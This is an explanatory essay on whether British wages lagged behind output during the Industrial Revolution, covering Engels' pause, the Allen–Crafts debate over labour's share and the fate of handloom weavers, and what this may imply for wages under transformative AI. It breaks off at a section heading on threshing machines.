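# Economic growth that bypasses workers: what the Industrial Revolution does and does not show about transformative AI

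## What it means for growth to bypass workers

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the 1760s, when machines and later steam power started to take over work that people had done by hand. It made Britain richer, and eventually most British workers too, but on the usual account they waited decades. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen called the decades of slow wage growth Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the distress of English workers in a book of 1845. Historians disagree about how large the gap was. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) uses newer estimates of output and prices and finds that labour's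 share of national income hardly moved.

The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. In Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?", 2026), Li Jia and Zhang Dandan say the outcome is open and depends largely on whether firms use AI mainly to do existing tasks more cheaply or to extend what people can do. The outcome could also be worse than a repeat, because Britain's pause ended and the next one might not if machines could do everything that people now do for pay.

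"Growth bypasses workers" can mean that pay falls, that pay rises more slowly than output, or that workers get a smaller fraction of national income. People often shift between these meanings, but a simple hypothetical economy shows that the three don't always occur together.

### Two real wages and labour's share

On an imaginary island, 100 workers make only cloth and buy all their food from abroad. In a year they weave 10,000 yards, which sell at £1 a yard, and each of them earns £60.

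Output per worker, or labour productivity, is real national output divided by the number of people at work. Here it is 100 yards.

The real wage can be measured in two ways, depending on which prices money pay is divided by. The real product wage is money pay divided by the prices of what the economy produces, which on the island comes to 60 yards of cloth. Employers care about this figure because it shows how much product it takes to cover one worker's pay. The real consumption wage is money pay divided by the prices of what workers buy, and it measures their standard of living. Suppose each islander spends £40 on 40 baskets of food and £20 on 20 yards of cloth. If the price of food rises while money pay and the price of cloth stay the same, the consumption wage falls but the product wage does not change.

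*Three Wages and Two Prices* (Pencavel, 2025) finds the same gap between the consumption wage and the product wage of American workers from 1948 to 2019. Both are the same money wage, adjusted for consumer prices in the first case and for the prices of domestic output in the second. The US consumer price index includes imports and sales taxes, which the index of domestic output prices leaves out. Consumer prices rose more over the period, so the consumption wage rose less than the product wage.

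Labour's share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The island pays out £6,000 in wages from an income of £10,000, so labour's share is 60 per cent. In general, write *w* for the money wage, *L* for the number of workers, *p* for the price of output and *Y* for the quantity of output. The wage bill is *wL* and national income is *pY*. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by both *p* and *L* gives

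$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

which is the real product wage divided by output per worker. On the island it is 60 yards over 100 yards. This is an identity: it holds by definition, whatever one believes about how employers set wages. It also gives historians a way to estimate the share in years for which they have no full accounts. They start from a year in which they know it, multiply by the growth of the product wage since then, and divide by the growth of output per worker. Crafts does this for Britain, starting from 1800.

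The wage in the formula has to represent everyone's pay, but most historical wage series cover only manual workers. Allen raises his series by 14 per cent throughout to account for the self-employed and people on salaries. If their pay grew faster or slower than manual pay, a constant mark-up will not capture the difference.

### Falling pay, lagging pay and a falling share

Now suppose better looms raise the island's output per worker by half, to 150 yards, and cloth still sells at £1. The table shows three things that might then happen to the islanders' pay. Its last row shows a different case, in which there are no better looms and some of the old ones break.

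| | Output per worker | Money wage | Price of a basket of food | Real product wage | Real consumption wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 yards | £60 | £1.00 | 60 yards | (base) | 60% |
| Better looms, pay falls | 150 yards | £54 | £1.00 | 54 yards | down 10% | 36% |
| Better looms, pay rises slowly | 150 yards | £75 | £1.00 | 75 yards | up 25% | 50% |
| Better looms, food gets dearer | 150 yards | £90 | £1.75 | 90 yards | unchanged | 60% |
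| Looms break | 90 yards | £54 | £1.00 | 54 yards | down 10% | 60% |

When pay rises slowly, every worker on the island is a quarter better off, but labour's share still falls by ten percentage points because the owners' income rises faster, from 40 yards per worker to 75. Someone who cares about poverty may be content with this outcome while someone who cares about inequality may not, even if they agree on the figures.

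Expensive food produces the opposite combination. Money wages have risen exactly as fast as output, so labour's share is still 60 per cent. But what an islander used to buy for £60 now costs £90 (£70 for the food and £20 for the cloth), the whole of the new wage. Output per worker is up by half, but living standards have not changed. The gain has gone to the foreigners who sell the food, not to the island's owners.

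An observer who put the consumption wage into the formula instead of the product wage would calculate labour's share as 40 per cent, and wrongly conclude that capital had gained at labour's expense. Crafts thinks a similar error distorted the British record. Exports such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper, so the prices of what Britain produced diverged from the prices of what its workers bought, and Allen had no annual index of output prices to correct for this. Allen reports that labour's share also falls when he calculates it from money values, so the formula alone does not settle their disagreement.

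Pay can fall without anyone else gaining, although falling pay is sometimes taken as proof that someone is. In the example of the broken looms, everyone on the island has lost in the same proportion.

It follows from the identity that saying the product wage grew more slowly than output per worker is the same as saying labour's share fell. The consumption wage, by contrast, can lag behind output per worker while the share holds steady. In either case, pay may have risen or fallen.

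Forecasts about AI need the same care. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the AI boom to slow the growth of wages and to speed up the decline of labour's share in the United States, but treats an actual fall in real wages as merely conceivable. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out what several assumptions about AI would imply for the US economy by 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. In the most extreme scenario labour's share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs ends up 11.5 per cent below the path it would have followed without AI, while pay in all other jobs ends up 34 per cent above its path. So a large fall in the share goes together with large gains for many workers. (Being below a path that was itself rising is also not the same as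 earning less than today.)

In that scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and average wages exclude them. Averages also hide what happens to workers in particular trades, such as the weavers of early industrial Britain.

### Why pay follows the marginal product

The identity describes how output and pay relate but doesn't explain why either changes. To explain those changes, economists distinguish two kinds of productivity. The average product of labour is output per worker. The marginal product is the extra output that one more worker would add, with the machines and everything else unchanged.

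Pay follows the marginal product. Suppose that a 101st worker on the island, using the old looms, would add 60 yards a year, worth £60. An employer gains by hiring that person for less than £60 and loses by paying more, so if employers compete for workers, they will bid the wage up to about £60. The average product of 100 yards doesn't affect the decision. When pay equals the marginal product, labour's share of output is the marginal product divided by the average product.

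Suppose next that the better looms do most of the weaving by themselves. The 100 islanders now produce 150 yards each, but an extra worker would have less to do, so a 101st would add only 54 yards. The average product has risen by half, but the marginal product has fallen by a tenth, and pay falls with the marginal product. The second row of the table shows this case.

Economists have generally presumed that the average and marginal products of labor rise together. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that theory does not guarantee this. They do rise together if output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard textbook model in which the marginal product is always the same fraction of the average. They also do so (given constant returns, meaning that twice the inputs yield twice the output) if firms can get as much capital as they want at the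 same price as before, because the gain from a better technique then has to go to wages rather than to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that this second condition holds in the long run. For the few years to 2030, they assume that capital becomes scarcer and that its owners keep part of the gain.

According to Acemoglu and Johnson, automation widens the gap between the two products. Its direct effect is displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do for pay. The strongest force in the other direction is new tasks, kinds of paid work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. These raise both the marginal product of labour and labour's share.

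Capital deepening, or growth in the amount of capital per worker, matters too. An extra weaver is normally worth more on an island with plenty of looms than on one with few, so capital deepening tends to raise pay. Its effect on labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital replaces labour. If the elasticity is below one, capital badly needs workers to go with it. As looms pile up, the return on each of them drops so steeply that the owners' part of income shrinks and labour's share rises. Above one, the additional capital can do much of the workers' job itself, its return holds up better, and labour's share falls, though pay may still be rising. At exactly one the shares stay put, as they do under Cobb-Douglas. (Strictly, what counts is capital per *effective* worker: a technique that lets one person do the work of two has the same effect here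 as doubling the workforce.)

All this assumes that employers compete for workers. Where they do not, pay can be lower than the marginal product. In CORE Econ's textbook account, *The supply side of the macroeconomy*, firms that face little competition for customers or workers keep more of each worker's output as profit. It can be hard to tell from the data whether pay has fallen behind marginal product or only behind average product. After 1973 the gap between productivity and pay in the United States widened, and the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity and Wages* offers two explanations: statisticians measure average productivity, whereas in theory marginal productivity sets wages, and unions had also grown weaker.

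### Transformative AI and AGI

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". For wages and output, the relevant comparison is with the Industrial Revolution, so AI is transformative if it changes the economy at least as much. This definition is loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would consist of.

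According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) gives a more measurable version, in which total factor productivity grows at three to five times its historical average rate or more. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour, capital and land do not explain. Allen estimates that in Britain it rose from 0.19 per cent a year before 1800 to 0.94 per cent between 1830 and 1860. The Industrial Revolution would roughly pass this test, since that is about a fivefold increase, but the increase took decades and the faster rate was still below one per cent a year.

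The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what machines can do, not how they affect the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines it as knowing how to use compute (the computing power available to run AI) to do every kind of work that people do, including physical work. The definition requires only that this be possible with some finite amount of compute, so AGI might still be so expensive that people keep many of their jobs. AGI could therefore leave the economy much as it was if compute were very scarce, while AI that falls short of AGI could transform it. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI and labour's share of income ends up at zero, which is the limiting case of the island's slow pay rise.

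In December 2026, the best AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But no system does everything that people do for pay, and AI is furthest from doing physical work. Economy-wide data had shown little effect on jobs and pay by September, when Korinek and colleagues called the effects "relatively muted". They add that this is equally consistent with a future of modest change and with the first stage of drastic change.

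### What might have ended the British pause

By Allen's figures, British wages began to keep pace with output around the 1840s. Allen explains this by capital accumulation: high profits paid for investment until the country had as much capital as the new technology required, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Other explanations focus on the supply of labour. Ricardo and Malthus, the leading economists of the early nineteenth century, expected population growth to push wages back to subsistence whenever they rose, so slower growth in the number of workers could have allowed wages to keep rising. Still other explanations focus on food prices. War, bad harvests and the Corn Laws (Britain's restrictions on imported grain) had kept food expensive, and American grain made it cheaper after 1870.

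Schooling and skill may have made workers more productive in the occupations that industry created. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise the occupations themselves, since in their account new tasks became widespread only after about 1850. They also emphasise workers' political and bargaining power. Early industrial workers could not vote and had no legal right to bargain collectively, so unions, a wider franchise and labour law may also have helped them.

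## Did British wages fall behind output between 1770 and 1860?

The case that wages fell behind output rests mainly on Allen's comparison of output per worker, which rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, with the real wage, which rose by 12 per cent. He took his output figures from estimates that the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley had published in 1992. He calculated the real wage by dividing Charles Feinstein's figures for the average earnings of manual workers by the cost of living, so it is a consumption wage. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

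The gap opened mostly after 1800. Between 1760 and 1800 output per worker and real wages both grew slowly, with wages growing slightly faster. Between 1800 and 1830 output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year while real wages did not grow at all, and Allen regards this as the main part of the pause. Wages started to rise after 1830 but still grew more slowly than output, mainly in the first years after that date. After 1860 they grew faster than output.

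To find out who received the difference, Allen multiplied the real wage by the number of people at work and the real rent of land by the area cultivated. He subtracted both from national output and counted the remainder as profits. On this reckoning, labour's share fell from between 55 and 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to below half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level around 1900. Capital's share rose from about 20 per cent to over 40. The profit rate (profits divided by the value of the capital stock) rose from near 10 per cent to 15 per cent early in the nineteenth century and passed 20 per cent by mid-century.

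Allen calculates profits as what remains of output after wages and rents, so an error in any of the three also affects profits. He therefore compared his profit rates with business records. The records of cotton firms imply returns of 9 to 13 per cent after depreciation around 1800, and those of wool and worsted firms imply 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s. The second range is lower than his own figure. He attributes the difference to the fact that about half of these firms' capital was credit to customers, and infers that the other half, the buildings and machines, earned over 20 per cent, which is possible only if the credit earned much less.

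The usual figures, 46 per cent growth in output per worker and 12 per cent in wages, also need correcting. Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker from Allen's sources and got 39 per cent. The 12 per cent for wages comes from Feinstein's original index, but most of Allen's paper uses Feinstein's money wages with a revised cost-of-living index, which gives 18 per cent. With both corrections, output per worker still grew about twice as much as wages, rather than nearly four times as much.

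### What a different price index does to the result

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of British gross domestic product (GDP). Allen had used figures for only five dates between 1760 and 1860 and interpolated the rest. The new data also included a GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the economy produces. Crafts combined these data with the money wages Allen had used, so any change in the result had to come from output or prices. He released his paper in 2020 and published it in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022 with the same conclusion.

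He found that output per worker rose 43.9 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while the real consumption wage rose 27.1 per cent and the real product wage 39.8 per cent. The table compares the two authors' estimates of annual growth, in per cent.

| | Output per worker (Allen) | Consumption wage (Allen) | Output per worker (Crafts) | Consumption wage (Crafts) | Product wage (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
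| 1760–1800 (Crafts: from 1770) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | – | – | – |

The new output figures matter most for 1800 to 1830, where they cut the growth of output per worker in half. The distance between output and the consumption wage shrinks from 0.63 percentage points a year to 0.16. (The two columns for the consumption wage differ a little although they rest on the same series, probably because Crafts averages five years around each date.)

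The product wage followed a different path from the consumption wage. It lagged far behind output per worker before 1800, then grew almost twice as fast as output for thirty years. Both measures use the same money wages, so the whole difference between them comes from prices. The levels Crafts reports imply that the cost of living rose by about 15 per cent relative to the price of British output between 1800 and 1840.

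Much of this comes from the falling price of exports such as cotton cloth, which made up a larger share of British output than of a labouring family's spending. An index of the terms of trade, or how many imports a given quantity of exports will buy, fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Workers were somewhat like the islanders whose food becomes more expensive.

The effect on labour's share is large. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8 per cent in 1800, which is Allen's average for the 1790s. With 1770 as 100, the product wage went from 104.2 in 1800 to 139.8 in 1840, and output per worker from 113.8 to 143.9. The share in 1840 is then

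$$55.8 \times \frac{139.8/104.2}{143.9/113.8} = 59.2 \text{ per cent.}$$

Using the consumption wage instead (109.3 in 1800 and 127.1 in 1840) and changing nothing else gives 51.3 per cent, compared with Allen's own figure of 49.0 for 1840. The choice of price index therefore explains about eight of the ten percentage points between the two estimates, and the output data and other details explain the remaining two.

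Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta (2021), in *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)*, distinguish a nominal labour share, the fraction of money income that goes to workers, from a real labour share, the fraction of the country's purchasing power that they command. An estimate that uses the consumption wage is close to this real share. It can show inequality in living standards, but not whether capitalists were taking a larger part of income from workers.

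In Crafts's figures, capitalists' share of income grew at the expense of landlords. Profits rose from 17.2 per cent of income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while the rent of land fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. But profits were already 25.9 per cent in 1800 and down to 24.2 in 1850, so the size of the rise depends a good deal on the final decade. The profit rate also rose mostly early on, from 9.8 per cent in 1770 to 15.3 in 1800, and was still only 15.9 in 1840.

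In these estimates, labour's share fell from 61.0 to 55.8 per cent between 1770 and 1800, mostly in the 1770s. Crafts suggests that if any fall in labour's share should be called Engels' pause, it is this earlier, shorter and shallower one.

### Labour's share without a price index

Allen also calculated labour's share from money values, which need no deflator. He took Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates of money income, replaced their wages with Feinstein's, and found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. If those figures are right, the price of cloth cannot explain all of the gap between wages and output.

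The estimates depend on the size of national income in pounds, especially around 1800, and nobody has a direct count. Deane and Cole estimated income from property using tax returns. Federico and colleagues point out a different weakness in the newer GDP data. Broadberry's team calculated money GDP by multiplying their real series by a price index and tying the result to a benchmark year, so an error in that index directly affects the product wage and Crafts's labour share.

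Social tables offer a check that avoids both problems, since they require neither a wage index nor a deflator. They are educated guesses, made by people living at the time, of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned on average. Allen returned to them in 2019. As Crafts reports the results, labour's share was 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846, while profits rose from 25.4 to 33.2 per cent and rents fell from 18.0 to 10.2. This casts doubt on Allen's 2009 estimates, which show labour's share falling over the same decades.

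### Day rates, yearly contracts and price baskets

The comparisons so far use Feinstein's money wages. Others think workers did better than his figures imply. Between 1780 and 1840, the real consumption wage rose by 12 per cent in Feinstein's index, 18 per cent in Allen's revision of it, 35 per cent in a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5 per cent in one by Gregory Clark. Output per worker rose by 38 per cent in the Broadberry data. If Clark is right, wages did not fall behind output, even when adjusted for the prices of the goods workers bought.

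Clark's wages are mainly day rates for farm labourers and building workers. But according to Allen, the disagreement comes from the price data rather than the pay data. Clark built a new index of consumer prices, which showed living costs rising less than Feinstein's did. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared the components and weights of the two indices one at a time. He accepted some of Clark's price series as improvements, rejected others, and combined the best of both into a new index. This index, which is the source of the 18 per cent figure, came out much closer to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's series shows a pause in real wages, though a milder one, and that his own model of growth fits that series almost as well.

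Clark also estimates that output per person grew by only 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, against 73 per cent in the estimates Allen prefers. Clark's growth estimate is lower because he uses a high figure for national income in 1801, which he defends by arguing that landlords and other owners evaded more tax than Deane and Cole had allowed for.

Clark's evidence of tax evasion is that rents on charity property were higher than the tax assessments. Allen replies that those rents come from new lettings, and that in the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars a new lease cost more than the average old one. He adds that Clark's index of house rents and Feinstein's rise by nearly the same amount from 1770 to 1860, but Clark's is far ahead around 1800, as one would expect if it picks up new leases first. He also cites three writers of the time who put national income at £204 million, £241 million and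 £243 million, in line with Deane and Cole's £232 million. If Clark's income for 1801 is too high, his labour share for that year is too low, and the share rose less afterwards than his figures show.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object to day rates for another reason. Converting a day rate into an annual income requires the number of days worked, which historians had usually assumed to be 250 a year from the Middle Ages on. They instead collected 6,800 payments to unskilled men in England hired by the year. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which the study values at the cost of a "respectability" basket: 2,500 calories a day, linen, lighting, fuel and an allowance for rent. The same basket serves as the price index, so board and lodging always count as one basket and all measured growth comes from cash. By 1850 cash made up about 70 per cent of total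 pay.

Pay for workers hired by the year grew faster than day rates. If men could move freely between annual and day work, day labourers must have earned as much as annual workers by working more days, and Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year had reached well over 300 days by the Industrial Revolution. This inference depends heavily on free movement, but when they allowed for day workers earning a premium of 5 to 25 per cent, the trend in income hardly changed.

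If it is right, much of the gain in yearly income was payment for extra days, and a day's pay bought little more than before. The extra days would also have raised yearly output per worker. Allen did not adjust his count of workers for a longer year, and he says some of the growth in output per worker may reflect harder work.

Humphries and Weisdorf set labour's share of income at 60 per cent in 1800, following Allen. In their series, the share fell below 60 per cent during early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65 per cent by the end of the period. They think this supports a "more nuanced version" of Engels' pause.

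Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two more optimistic wage series to Feinstein's, which already measures earnings rather than wage rates. He notes that using either one would raise the estimate of labour's share in the first half of the nineteenth century, so his conclusion that the share held up does not depend on choosing a favourable wage series.

Federico and colleagues produced the most recent of these estimates. They added up the wages of six groups of English workers, separating men from women, day labour from annual service and, for men, skilled from unskilled, and allowed the number of working days to change over time. In their 25-year averages, labour's share declined through the eighteenth century to an all-time low of about 40 per cent around 1798, then recovered to 46.5 per cent around 1838. This is a real share, calculated using the prices workers paid, and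 Allen found a fall on the same kind of measure. Their estimates of the share are lower than those in other studies, partly because they leave out children's earnings and may undercount those of commercial and professional employees. They also take their day wages and prices from Clark and some of their figures for working days from Humphries and Weisdorf, so the result is not independent evidence for the optimists.

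| Estimate of labour's share | About 1800 | About 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, with the consumption wage | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| Allen, in money terms | 50% | 45% |
| Allen's later work, from social tables | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Crafts, with the product wage | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Clark, from adding up incomes | 57.7% | 64.5% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 60% (by assumption) | about 65% (by 1850) |
| Federico and colleagues, real share | about 40% | 46.5% |

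Only the two estimates from Allen's 2009 paper fall. Counting rows is a poor way to settle the matter, because several use the same wage, price or output data. All of them also have to estimate the value of self-employed people's labour. *Labour market concentration since the British Industrial Revolution*, from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, cautions that the only public long-run measure of labour's share in the UK still depends on assumptions about the self-employed. Still, the social tables and the product wage, which are separate methods, both suggest that labour's share probably did not fall much, if at all, between 1800 and 1840. Whether workers' living standards lagged behind output per worker depends on which wage and price estimates one accepts. They lagged on Feinstein's and Allen's figures, barely lagged on Humphries and Weisdorf's, and did not lag on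 Clark's.

Several findings hold whichever series is used. Real consumption wages rose between 1780 and 1840, but slowly. Even Clark's series shows growth of only about 0.6 per cent a year. Capital's share of national income rose and land's share fell between the late eighteenth century and the 1860s. Both Allen and Crafts find that wages grew much faster after 1830 than in the previous thirty years.

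### Slow productivity growth and late steam power

Wages may have grown slowly because there was little growth to share. Crafts estimates that output grew by 1.6 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Labour grew by 1.3 per cent a year and, with a weight of 0.6 (roughly its share of income), accounts for 0.78 percentage points of that growth. Capital accounts for another 0.43 and land for almost nothing. This leaves total factor productivity growth of 0.38 per cent a year, up from 0.32 between 1770 and 1800. It reached 0.64 per cent only after 1830.

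Total factor productivity growth can also be calculated as the average growth of wages, profit rates and rents, each weighted by its share of income. The returns to labour, capital and land can rise together only if total factor productivity grows. When it grows by 0.38 per cent a year and labour has a weight of 0.6, product wages can rise by at most about 0.63 per cent a year unless profit rates or rents fall. They actually grew by 0.59 per cent. Calculated from wages, profit rates and rents, however, total factor productivity grew by 0.54 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, which is still modest. The two methods should agree, and Crafts attributes the discrepancy to imperfect data.

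Allen and Crafts differ on how suddenly productivity growth rose, which matters for explaining the pause in wages. Allen estimates that total factor productivity growth jumped from 0.19 per cent a year before 1800 to 0.69 per cent after it, and his growth model treats this jump as the shock that held wages back. Crafts finds hardly any jump before 1830. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also describes a gradual process, in which English productivity had been growing since 1600. Population growth could explain slow wage growth without such a shock, and Crafts and Mills attribute most of the slow growth in real wages to it.

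These famous inventions had so little effect partly because they affected few workers directly. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce even in 1851, and the new techniques had changed little in farming and most services. Steam was particularly slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points a year between 1830 and 1850, and peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, about a hundred years after the patent. In 1830 British engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in total. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and high-pressure engines became common only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

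By the time steam was raising productivity much, wages were rising too, so the earlier pause in wage growth is hard to explain as the result of a powerful new technology that enriched its owners but not workers. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a template for AI, and that economists who want a historical case of rapid labour-saving progress reducing labour's share must look elsewhere. His claim is about the national figures, and he does not deny that machines ruined some workers, above all handloom weavers.

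The evidence mostly supports him on labour's share. His point about speed is stronger, because it holds even on Allen's figures, in which total factor productivity grew by less than 0.7 per cent a year before 1830. But the point about speed also weakens the case for optimism about AI. If labour's share held up in Britain while productivity grew by a fraction of a per cent a year, that is little evidence about what would happen if AI made productivity grow several times as fast.

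## Machines that replaced a trade: spinners, handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Machines took over two trades in the British cotton industry, spinning in the late eighteenth century and weaving in the first half of the nineteenth. Mechanical spinning gave handloom weavers about twenty years of high pay. Then their pay collapsed, and machines eventually wiped out their trade.

Both were cases of displacement. Acemoglu and Johnson describe two forces that can offset it even if no new kinds of work appear. The industry that automates may sell so much more at its lower price that it needs extra people for the tasks machines can't yet do. Other industries may also hire if their goods or services complement the cheaper product.

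Both forces depend on how strongly sales respond to a lower price. Suppose a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit, and the price, to a fraction *a* of what they were. Suppose also that sales have a constant price elasticity *ε*, so that a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about *ε* per cent. Sales then grow by a factor of $a^{-\varepsilon}$, and employment in the mechanised trade changes by a factor of

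$$a \times a^{-\varepsilon} = a^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the machine does away with nine-tenths of the labour, *a* is 0.1. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment roughly triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by about two-thirds. People who do the next step by hand are better placed, because they need as many hours per unit as before and any rise in sales means more work for them. (The price of the finished product includes their labour, so it falls by less than the price of what they work on, and sales grow by less than the formula suggests.)

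### Cheap yarn made work for weavers

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's mule, a spinning machine of about 1780, took 2,000 hours. Mules with 100 spindles took 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules took 300 around 1795.

Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s. Spinning it by hand at the old rate would have taken 13 billion hours a year, or more than four million people working 3,000 hours each. Nobody would have paid for that, so most of the machine-made yarn must have been extra output rather than a replacement for hand-spun yarn. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, and from 6 to 42 per cent of exports.

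All this yarn had to be woven, and until about 1806 families did almost all cotton weaving at home on handlooms. The work was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many former spinners took it up. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, roughly 1780 to 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond noted that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after riots in 1779, and thought this was because expanding trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced.

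Benjamin Schneider's research suggests that many spinners fared worse than this. *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* (Schneider 2024) estimates that spinning employed up to 8 per cent of the population by about 1770, and an earlier working paper puts the figure at up to 20 per cent of women and children. In *Stranded spinsters*, Schneider and Jane Humphries suggest that historians neglected hand spinners partly because nearly all of them were women and children working at home.

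Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job Destroying Technology* also uses a Poor Law survey from the early 1830s, to which 1,563 parishes replied. In 34 per cent of them women had little or irregular work, and in 14 per cent they had none. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted. But the survey came half a century after the first mules, and the percentages alone can't separate the loss of spinning from other reasons why women lacked work. Still, weaving was concentrated in Lancashire, so it could add as many jobs as spinning lost and still do little for the many spinners who lived far away.

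### The collapse of handloom weavers' pay

The statistician George Wood compiled the standard figures for the cotton industry in 1910. Pay is in old pence (d) a week, with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

| | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Factory pay | Weavers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 60,000 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 90,000 | 184,000 | 121d | 240d |
| 1820 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 124d | 99d |
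| 1831 (pay: 1830) | 187,000 | 240,000 | – | 75d |
| 1850 | 331,000 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 452,000 | 3,000 | – | – |

Weavers earned twice as much as factory workers in 1806 and a fifth less in 1820. To get the average for the whole industry, weight each group's pay by its numbers (in thousands):

$$1806:\ \frac{90 \times 121 + 184 \times 240}{274} \approx 201\text{d} \qquad 1820:\ \frac{126 \times 124 + 240 \times 99}{366} \approx 108\text{d}$$

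Average pay nearly halved in the country's most innovative industry. The whole drop came from falling pay among weavers, since factory pay rose slightly and the share of workers in each group hardly changed. (Acemoglu and Johnson's text gives total employment in 1820 as 336,000, apparently a misprint, since their table adds up to 366,000.)

Weavers' real pay falls steeply on both Allen's price index and Clark's, so the dispute over price indices doesn't matter much here. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy if he spent his whole weekly income on just one of them. The average of the four weights fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

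Weavers' costs also fell much less than their pay. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs took 5.25 shillings of that in 1814 and 4.25 in 1833, leaving 83 per cent less for food and clothing. Weavers were also working much longer by the 1830s, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The committee's evidence came partly from weavers who were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

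The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, came too late to explain all of it. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and in the previous decade a power loom had hardly worked faster than a handloom. Yet the industry's average pay had already fallen to 150d by 1815. Factory pay had stayed near 120d, so weavers' pay must have fallen by about 30 per cent. Crowding probably explains much of this early fall, because anyone could take up weaving and the number of weavers had nearly doubled since 1788. Wartime disruption to trade may also have contributed.

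The power loom became more important later, as the number in use rose from 14,150 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, one power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. From then on, handloom weavers could charge no more to weave a yard of cloth than factories did, and that limit kept falling as the machines improved.

### Why the weavers stayed

The number of handloom weavers kept rising while their pay fell, and did not drop below 240,000 until after 1831. This was partly because weavers disliked factories. At home they could decide when and how hard to work, and E. P. Thompson, a historian of the English working class, thought they gave up that independence only when poverty forced them to.

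Handloom weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Spinning, the trade closest to weaving, was already mechanized. Enclosure had turned much common land into private farms, which probably made it harder to go back to the countryside. Cheaper cloth left customers with more to spend on other things, but clothing was a small part of most families' budgets, so this created little work elsewhere.

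Factory jobs eventually outnumbered the lost handloom jobs, but this took a generation. The cotton industry employed 371,000 people in 1850, hardly more than in 1820, although its intake of raw cotton had roughly doubled by the early 1830s.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

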